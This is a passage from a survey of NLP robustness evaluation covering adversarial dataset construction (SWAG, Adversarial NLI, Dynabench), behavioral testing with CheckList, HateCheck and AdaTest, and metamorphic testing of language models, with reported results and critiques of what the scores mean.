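In 2020, it was hard to imagine a program for most tasks that could reliably edit an example so that its correct answer changed. Language models have made this much easier. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edited SNLI hypotheses in 90 minutes. A small pretrained model scored 89.0 percent on the ordinary test set and 83.2 percent on the edits. After training on the edits as well, it scored 87.9 percent on a second set of generated edits, up from 85.0 percent.

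Lin checked only a tenth of the edits by hand, so wrong labels could account for some of the initial drop. The instructions also required contradictions to be obvious, which rules out the subtle cases that experts would look for. GPT-4 and other models wrote very repetitive SNLI hypotheses from scratch, so the second set may share patterns with the first, and some of the improvement could come from learning these patterns in Gemini's output.

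Generated edits also vary in their value as training data. *Macro* (2026) presents a method for training a language model to write better edits in several languages. It reports that these edits improved a classifier on two datasets, while edits from another method lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 2.2 percent.

Language models are much less reliable when an edit must cross their own decision boundary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits that worked tended to be much larger than necessary, and small edits often failed to change the answer. The models rarely tried to predict how they would respond to the edited text, and telling them to do so did not help significantly.

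## Data written to fool a model

Gardner and colleagues wanted the editors of contrast sets to work without seeing a model's answers. Other researchers did the opposite and used a model to select examples for a dataset. In adversarial filtering, software discards existing examples that are easy for a model. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples while a model answers them, and researchers keep the ones the model gets wrong for the test set.

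### Filtering out easy examples

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used filtering to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings come from real captions. People leave clues when they write wrong answers, so a language model wrote those, producing 1,023 candidates per question. A program then looked for candidates that were hard to tell from the real ending:

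1. It split the questions at random, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
2. It trained a set of small classifiers on the training part to recognize real endings.
3. In the test part, it took wrong endings that the classifiers had scored below the real one and replaced them with candidates that scored higher.
4. It made a new random split and started again.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and the order of common words. Their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any generated ending that they preferred to the real one. People answered 88 percent of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60 percent correctly.

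That gap closed within months, when BERT came out and largely solved SWAG. The filter could remove only clues that its small classifiers could detect, and BERT could probably detect others. *HellaSwag* (2019) kept the procedure but used stronger models as filters and longer descriptions. Chandak and colleagues' results using only the answer choices showed that this did not get rid of the clues either.

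A later filter, AFLite, deletes whole examples instead of replacing wrong answers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe how it works. A pretrained model, fine-tuned on a separate sample, first turns each example into a list of numbers. The program trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists, and each classifier predicts the labels of examples it has not seen. The predictability of example i is

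p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.

If 50 classifiers predict an example's label and 45 are right, its predictability is 0.9. The program deletes the most predictable examples above a chosen threshold, then repeats the process with new classifiers trained on the rest until it finds too few to delete. The idea is that if simple classifiers can learn to predict a label from other examples, the label probably follows from a pattern in the dataset. But some of these patterns are legitimate, as with Gururangan and colleagues' "easy" examples.

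### One round of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write examples to fool live models over three rounds. The first round targeted a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

A worker sees a short Wikipedia passage and a label, and must write a hypothesis that fits the label but that BERT will misclassify. In one example, the passage mentions the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the label is "entailment". The worker writes that another individual "laid waste to" him. BERT predicts "neutral", so the attempt succeeds, and the worker explains why BERT might have failed (it may not have learned the phrase). If BERT had predicted the correct label, the worker would have seen its probabilities for the three labels and tried again, up to five times.

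Two other workers then label the pair. Here both chose "entailment", so the pair counts as a verified error. If the two disagree, a third worker labels it too, and the pair is dropped if the dispute remains. Writers earn a bonus for each verified error.

At the end of the first round, Nie and colleagues built a test set entirely from verified errors. The training set also included pairs that BERT got right. They then trained stronger models on the old and new data, and these became the next target. In the second and third rounds, the target was a group of RoBERTa models. A randomly chosen model from the group answered each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Writers got up to ten tries in these rounds, and the third round added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides.

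| Round | Target | Training pairs | Test pairs | Verified errors (% of pairs written) | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The models' accuracy on each round's test set, in percent, is below. Random guessing would score 33. All the models had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and all but the first two had also trained on a fact-checking dataset. XLNet is another pretrained model from 2019.

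| Model | Rounds in training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | None | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT | 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
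| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

Training on examples from one round improved accuracy on that round's test set. RoBERTa's accuracy on the second test set rose from 19.3 to 44.3 percent after it trained on second-round examples. The writers then found new weaknesses, and the same model scored only 20.4 percent on the third test set.

The bottom row makes me doubt how much the models learned about inference. On the second and third test sets, RoBERTa gains less than three points from seeing the premise. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of these test sets. But the hypothesis-only model is about ten points or more above chance on them, so most of RoBERTa's accuracy above chance could come from clues in the hypotheses. Selecting examples that a model gets wrong may even create such clues, as deleting easy examples can.

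There is some evidence of broader learning. Training on the three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Naik and colleagues' antonym test from 81.6 to 85.9 percent, and on their number test from 62.1 to 80.6 percent. The gain on the number test is weaker evidence, since the simple rules that Liu and colleagues found do about as well. Accuracy hardly changed on the two tests that add "true is true" or "false is not true".

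To find out what had fooled the models, Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a linguist spend several hundred hours classifying all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning they require (*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, 2020). Reasoning about numbers was required in 41 percent of the first round's examples, 38 percent of the second's and 20 percent of the third's. In one example, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019 because two films have that name. The share may have fallen because the models got better with numbers and the writers moved on to other tricks, or because the third round used new sources, which may contain fewer dates than Wikipedia.

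### Reading comprehension and Dynabench

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to SQuAD-style questions against three increasingly strong models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A worker wrote a question about a paragraph and highlighted the answer. If the word-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the worker's was above 40 percent, the model won and the worker had to try again. Workers beat BiDAF 59 percent of the time, BERT 47 percent and RoBERTa 44 percent. The study collected 12,000 questions for each model.

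Questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, whose F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, the original BERT had an exact match score of zero on the questions written against it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, the new copy scored 18.9. They suggest writing questions against several models to reduce this dependence.

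Dynabench, a website that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, presented, was meant to turn such rounds into a permanent replacement for fixed benchmarks. Visitors or paid workers try to fool a current model, other people check the successes, and the new data goes into testing and training its successor. It opened with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Verified errors (%) |
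|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9 |

Kiela and colleagues cite these error rates as proof that NLP was far from solved. The 33.2 percent figure for NLI is puzzling because over 99 percent of the NLI examples come from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, in which only 9.5 percent were verified errors. The figure may describe only the small fourth round.

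In the sentiment project, workers who edited a sentence from a real review wrote more diverse text than workers who started from nothing. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the examples instead of crowd workers. For about half of the entries after the first round, they also wrote a minimally edited version with the opposite label, much like a contrast set.

The platform soon grew beyond collecting data. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service to which researchers submit a model instead of its answers, which lets the service score memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added a library for setting up new tasks on the site.

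### Whether such data help training

Ordinary and adversarial datasets usually differ in their writers and source texts as well as in method. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA (another pretrained model), or with no model. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled a model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

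For each passage, Kaushik and colleagues counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They put those questions in one training set, the same number of random questions from the group writing against BERT in a second, and the same number of ordinary questions in a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. These are RoBERTa's exact match scores after training on each:

| Training questions | Bartolo's RoBERTa set | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
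|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| Written against BERT, successful or not | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the first two test sets, which people had also written to fool a model, and worsened them on the other three. The pattern was similar across the study's 12 outside datasets. On nine of them, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than on questions that had fooled it, and on six the difference was more than ten points.

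Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. On SQuAD, RoBERTa lost one point when trained on random questions from the adversarial group, and more than six when trained only on those that had fooled BERT. Selection changes what the questions are about. In held-out samples of about 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so a set of its failures contains few questions about them, although real users often ask such questions.

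Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought one round was too few. They used only ten paragraphs so that they could run 20 rounds of NLI writing, each taking about a day. One group of workers wrote without a model, one against a fixed RoBERTa, and one against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. For the test set, NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses on the same paragraphs without a model.

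After four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results, but its benefit then leveled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group was ahead, with an accuracy of 84.4 percent. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79 percent. People scored 93.2 percent. The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and a hypothesis-only model did worse on them (69.7 percent against 75.4), but each cost about twice as much.

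These results conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues ran the equivalent of a first round, and ordinary data also worked better in the first rounds of Wallace and colleagues' study. With little training data, a model benefits most from common cases, which adversarial writers avoid because the target model already handles them. After hundreds of examples about the same paragraph, ordinary writers mostly repeat themselves, and unusual examples become more valuable. Wallace and colleagues also trained on all verified examples, whether or not they had fooled the model, which avoids the worst of the selection problem.

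The test sets differ too. Kaushik and colleagues tested mainly on text from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues' gain was on the paragraphs used in training. On HANS and the mismatched MultiNLI test set, Wallace and colleagues found about the same accuracy with all three kinds of data. So neither study shows that adversarial data makes models more robust on unrelated text. Running twenty rounds on thousands of paragraphs might show this, but it would be very expensive.

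Adding adversarial questions to a model's usual training data is safer than replacing that data with them. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions written to fool it instead of 10,000 from SQuAD, its F1 on SQuAD fell from 82.8 to 72.1. When they added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, its F1 on SQuAD was 86.5, compared with 86.3 without them, and its F1 on the questions written to fool it rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

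### The dispute over such data as tests

Supporters of adversarial test sets mainly claim that the sets expose real failures and stay useful for longer. The first claim is well supported for Adversarial NLI. People other than the writers confirmed every test label, and the linguist who classified the development examples disagreed with only 2 to 3 percent of the labels. Models that scored over 90 percent on MultiNLI got most examples in the later test sets wrong. On the second claim, GPT-3 was barely above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, while systems had reached human-level scores on GLUE within about a year. An Adversarial NLI example cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 cents for SNLI, but Kiela and colleagues argue that this could be better value if the dataset stays useful for longer. They also argue that the worst case matters more than the average for systems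 people depend on.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples that current models fail on is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A test of reading should cover everything that reading requires, but keeping only the examples that a target model gets wrong drops the skills it already has. A new model could then lack one of those skills without losing any points. This selection also favors models that differ from the target model, because their new mistakes are mostly on examples that were left out of the test.

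In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) adds that absolute scores on such data mean very little, because the target model fails by construction. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of inputs. It will get about 1,000 of 100,000 questions wrong, and it will score zero on a test set made of those 1,000. A model that errs on half of all inputs would also score zero on a test set made from its own errors, so you can't tell from the zero how often either model fails. A third model that errs on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the first, would score about 95 percent on the first model's test set, even though it makes five times as many mistakes as the first.

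A test set written to fool one model can make that model look worse than a weaker one, as happened in Adversarial NLI. After training on the first round, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the first test set (68.7 against 44.2 percent) and on MultiNLI (90.9 against 86.3). On the second test set, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 19.3 percent and BERT scored 32.6.

Phang and colleagues studied the problem by running AFLite on four datasets, with each of 18 models in turn as the filter. On the full MultiNLI validation set, most of the models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45 percent. The scores were then so close together that a few examples could change the ranking, which also depended on which model had been the filter. Models dropped several places when the filter shared their pretraining, except for the weakest,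 which were already at the bottom.

On SNLI and MultiNLI, stronger filters also left examples whose labels the original workers had agreed on less. Some of these examples may be difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabeled. Bowman points out that even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, so that person would score zero on a test set made up only of those cases.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence about human-written examples because few such datasets exist. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models without adversarial training scored near chance and RoBERTa scored well below it, but the largest models did better. On Bartolo and colleagues' questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher. I think these sets can therefore be used to compare models unlike the one they were written to fool, provided they are not the only test.

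Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with broader coverage, more reliable labels, separate tests for social bias and enough examples to detect small differences. This is expensive too. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

They see a use for adversarial competitions, which compare how hard several systems are to fool. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative than a score on the successful examples alone, because it also counts the examples that the model got right. In Adversarial NLI, that share fell from 18.3 percent in the first round to 6.9 percent on Wikipedia passages in the third, even though the writers had more tries. This rate depends on the skill and pay of the attackers, as it does when red teams probe chatbots today. It measures resistance to people who are looking for mistakes, and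 ordinary users may run into far fewer of them.

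## Behavioral testing with CheckList and its successors

People who try to fool a model choose their own tricks and may overlook whole kinds of mistakes. To make testing more systematic, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that gives testers a list of skills to work through. The approach comes from black-box testing in software engineering, where testers run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. It works on any model, including commercial models that outsiders can use only through a paid service.

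### Capabilities and test types

CheckList arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple, labeled examples of one behavior. Its model is the unit test, a small check that an engineer writes for one part of a program.
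- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the answer alone.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs of two related runs with each other. They therefore need no gold labels, and a tester can apply them to raw text such as tweets. Invariance tests detect oversensitivity, while directional tests can also detect overstability.

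A small suite for sentiment analysis might start with the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester fills the first slot with "didn't" and "can't say I", the second with "love" and "like", and the third with "food", "flight" and "service". The tool combines every filler with every other, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. Ten fillers per slot would give 1,000. To help the tester build the lists, a language model suggests words for a blank, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret" for "I really ___ the flight". The tester then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

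The failure rate is the number of failed cases divided by the number of cases. If a model calls 9 of the 12 sentences positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75 percent. Here is the suite with one test of each type, and the failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues found for Google's commercial sentiment service:

| Capability | Type | Example | Failure | Google's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
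| Negation | Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Any answer but "negative" | 76.4 |
| Names | Invariance | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" in a tweet | The answer changes, and its probability moves by more than 0.1 | 20.8 |
| Vocabulary | Directional | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | The sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 34.6 |

The 0.1 margin keeps trivial fluctuations from counting as failures. A model passes if the insult raises a tweet's score from 0.30 to 0.35, but fails if the insult raises it to 0.45.

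### Failures on three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. Some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
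| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The first two rows are lenient, since either "positive" or "neutral" counts as correct. The commercial services still failed nearly every sentence with the negation at the end. Their providers listed social media as an intended use, yet the two research models did better on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer. The last row is unfair to the research models, because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Excluding that row, RoBERTa does fairly well on negation.

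The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were right about 91 percent of the time on the benchmark, more often than people. But on pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT wrongly treated the questions as duplicates 98 percent of the time, and RoBERTa did so 34 percent of the time.

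RoBERTa's errors on passive questions suggest that it may use the order of the names as a shortcut. It wrongly judged 98.6 percent of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" to differ in meaning. It also wrongly judged every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" to mean the same thing. Name order can't be its only rule, because it also treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

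Ribeiro and colleagues tested the reading comprehension of a BERT model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD. The model failed every test case in which the question contained a negation, such as "Who is not an actor?" after a passage about an editor and an actor. It also showed a gender bias. When the passage stated that a man was not a doctor but a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, it was wrong only 3.2 percent of the time.

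### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate depends on the tester's lists as well as on the model. Suppose a model handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I". It fails 6 of the 12 sentences above, or 50 percent. If the tester adds "couldn't say I" and "wouldn't say I", and the model fails on those too, the same model now fails 18 of 24, or 75 percent. Generating many sentences from one template doesn't make the rate more precise, because they tend to pass or fail together.

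As with HANS, the failure rate does not estimate how often a model will fail in use. BERT got 91.5 percent of the film review sentences with a negation right, but it failed 84.8 percent of the template sentences that end with a negation. Both figures can be correct if reviewers seldom put the negation at the end. The template text is also stilted. One test sentence is "It isn't a lousy customer service", and another mentions Tuesday before criticizing a pilot, which few travelers would do.

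The expected answers in a CheckList test are the tester's judgments. RoBERTa failed every case in which pairs like "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" counted as duplicates, but a person could reasonably want different advice for each. A questionable expectation in a template affects every test case built from it.

These objections matter less for a developer who wants to find and fix faults. "The food is not poor" is a simple English sentence, and a service that gets it wrong has a problem regardless of its exact failure rate.

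### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis, and had fixed many errors reported by customers. In a session of about five hours, they devised roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. Some covered cases Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many previously unknown bugs and planned to adopt the method. The session had no comparison group, so another careful testing method might also have found new bugs in the same time.

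The second study did have one. Eighteen people with experience in NLP spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task, in three groups of six. The first group had no special help, the second got the list of capabilities, and the third got the list and the template tool. Averages per person:

| | Unaided | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
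| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counts as serious if the tester rated it at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 means worth investigating and fixing. Another person later rated the bugs, with nearly identical results overall.

The list accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional bugs participants found. The template tool multiplied the number of cases by 40 but accounts for only the other 0.7, which is small compared with the variation between people. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about the other two types.

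### HateCheck

A general list of capabilities leaves out much that matters for a particular task. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test suite for software that detects hate speech. To decide what to test, the researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that monitor online hate or support its targets. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to condemn them, so the suite tests for that error.

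HateCheck has 3,728 short texts in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible, much as contrast sets do, such as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labeled every text, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so the suite covers only clear cases.

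They tested BERT fine-tuned on each of two collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. Accuracy in percent:

| Texts | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
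| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by their targets | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective and the BERT models seem to react to hateful phrases and miss the surrounding words that reverse their meaning. SiftNinja scored 96.2 percent on negated hate because it labeled almost everything harmless. Testers can see this only because the suite includes both hateful and harmless text.

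Because the suite fills each template with seven groups in turn, it can also reveal differences between groups that a single accuracy score would hide. The first BERT model correctly labeled 34.9 percent of the template texts about women, compared with 69 to 74 percent for each of the other six groups.

The overall scores mean little because hateful texts make up 69 percent of the suite. A program that flagged everything would score 69 percent and beat both BERT models (63.2 and 60.2). Only 5 to 6 percent of the tweets used to train those models were hateful. Röttger and colleagues recommend the suite as a supplement to tests on real posts, and warn that good results show only the absence of particular weaknesses.

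*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the tests to ten languages, dropping reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) tested ChatGPT on this suite of 36,582 texts.

### AdaTest

Writing varied tests is slow, and people run out of ideas. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had a language model, GPT-3, propose them. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

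1. The tester supplies a few tests on a topic, which the model under test may well pass.
2. AdaTest puts about seven of them in a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones.
3. The program runs these on the model under test and lists those closest to failing first.
4. The tester reads the top few and keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt.

The suggestions move step by step toward failures. One tester began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment service gave a 0 percent chance of being positive. Later suggestions were also negative, but the service gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 28 percent chance of being positive and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 94 percent chance.

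Ten people with a background in machine learning used both AdaTest and CheckList to test Microsoft's service and GPT-2, a text generator. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another experiment, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would call toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by writing their own, but they always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold increase.

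These studies also show that passing a test proves little. Microsoft's service had failed only 4 percent of a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences, and had made no errors on a test of negated positive sentences. AdaTest's users found many failures on the same two topics. The service called "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral, and it called "I couldn't wait to leave" positive. It had also passed simple fairness tests such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues had refused in 2020 to treat this as proof that it was fair. Starting from such tests, AdaTest's users soon found that the service labeled "I am a racial minority" negative.

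A tester's identity also affects what they find. Half of the 24 participants were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements on behalf of both sides. Other people from the side that a statement was meant to represent judged whether they might post something like it themselves. They approved statements written by members of their own side twice as often as those written by outsiders.

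Ribeiro and Lundberg then used failed tests to repair RoBERTa. Training on sentences from CheckList templates often fixed failures on one topic but caused new ones on others. For example, after training on pairs like "more patient" and "less irritable", the model also began to treat "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. Repeated rounds of AdaTest caught such side effects. On an outside set of question pairs, the original model scored 44.4 percent. The score was 32.9 percent after repair with templates and 53.8 percent after repair with AdaTest.

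### Metamorphic testing of language models

AdaTest still needs a person to decide which tests are valid. Metamorphic testing can do without one, at least until a test fails. According to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, three computer scientists proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct outputs are hard to know. A tester may not know the square of a large number, but can check that a program gives the same result for x and −x. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

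Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are inputs and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the system's outputs. For a language model, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ "the answers mean the same". If Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not, at least one answer is wrong. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are relations of this kind, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, found that such work on language models grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

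Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tested 36 on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. The models violated the relations 18 percent of the time on average, with rates from 0 to 80 percent depending on the relation. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which presents the software, gives an example in which GPT-4o read that glaciers form in cirques and was asked what glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the software added extra spaces to the input.

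#### False alarms

Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the violations and judged 38 percent to be false alarms. The false alarm rate varied from 0 to 70 percent by relation and task. Often the program had changed the input too much, for example by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". In other cases both answers were acceptable. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may say "son" once and "successor" the next time. The highest violation rate, 80 percent, came from a task with many such alternatives, so that figure probably overstates the models' errors.

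A language model can also answer the same input differently on different runs, so some violations may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues ran every violating test ten times in total. Only 28 percent of the violations occurred in all ten runs, although 62 percent occurred in most of them. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems too optimistic without a baseline for how often the answer changes when the input stays the same.

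Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList's capabilities for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but some of the relations they test are doubtful. They count it as an error when a model labels "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative. They also saw a possible sign of gender bias when the label changed from negative for "The traffic is heavy" to neutral for "She thinks the traffic is heavy". But that edit also turns a statement of fact into a report of someone's opinion, and a version with "he" would be needed to separate the two effects.

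#### Relations from logic

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced false alarms in *LGMT* by taking their relations from formal logic. A program translates a premise into a formula, rewrites the formula using a law that preserves its truth, and has a language model translate the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which has the same logical consequences.

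Six models from 2024 and 2025 each violated between 20.8 and 29.4 percent of 3,091 such pairs. Repeating or reordering premises caused the fewest violations, with an average rate of 16.3 percent. Replacing meaningful words with labels such as "property P" led to a rate of 33.1 percent. The rate was 33.8 percent for a group of changes that included adding an obviously false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one".

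GPT-5.2 answered 73.3 percent of the original problems correctly, but answered both versions correctly for only 56.8 percent. It therefore got the original right and the other version wrong in 16.5 percent of pairs. Its total violation rate was 26.8 percent, so about 10 percent of pairs were violations in which its original answer was already wrong.

Zhou and colleagues report that 5 of 360 violations, or 1.4 percent, were false alarms. But GPT-5.4 screened all 360 first and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so any false alarm it missed was not counted. The true rate is probably still well below 38 percent, because the logic is exact and the models had to choose one of three labels, which makes it unlikely that two answers would both be acceptable.

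None of these tests can detect a wrong answer that never changes. In 27 percent of Cho and colleagues' tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. Labeled examples would catch those errors. But in another 11 percent, the original answer was right and the relation failed, and checking only that answer would have missed the failure.

Terragni suggests using the relations mainly to track changes. A company can choose five to ten that suit its product and run them whenever the model or prompt changes. A steady level of false alarms matters less in this use, because a sudden rise in violations is still a warning. Zheng and colleagues describe similar tests for agents, which act on other software as well as producing text. If two requests to book a flight mean the same thing, the test compares the final state of the system after each request instead of the wording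 of the replies.

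## A statistical account of where artifacts come from

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. That includes both the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews and the one between "nobody" and SNLI hypotheses that contradict their premises. Many people would call only the second an artifact, but the paper proposes dropping that distinction, which is hard to state as a rule.

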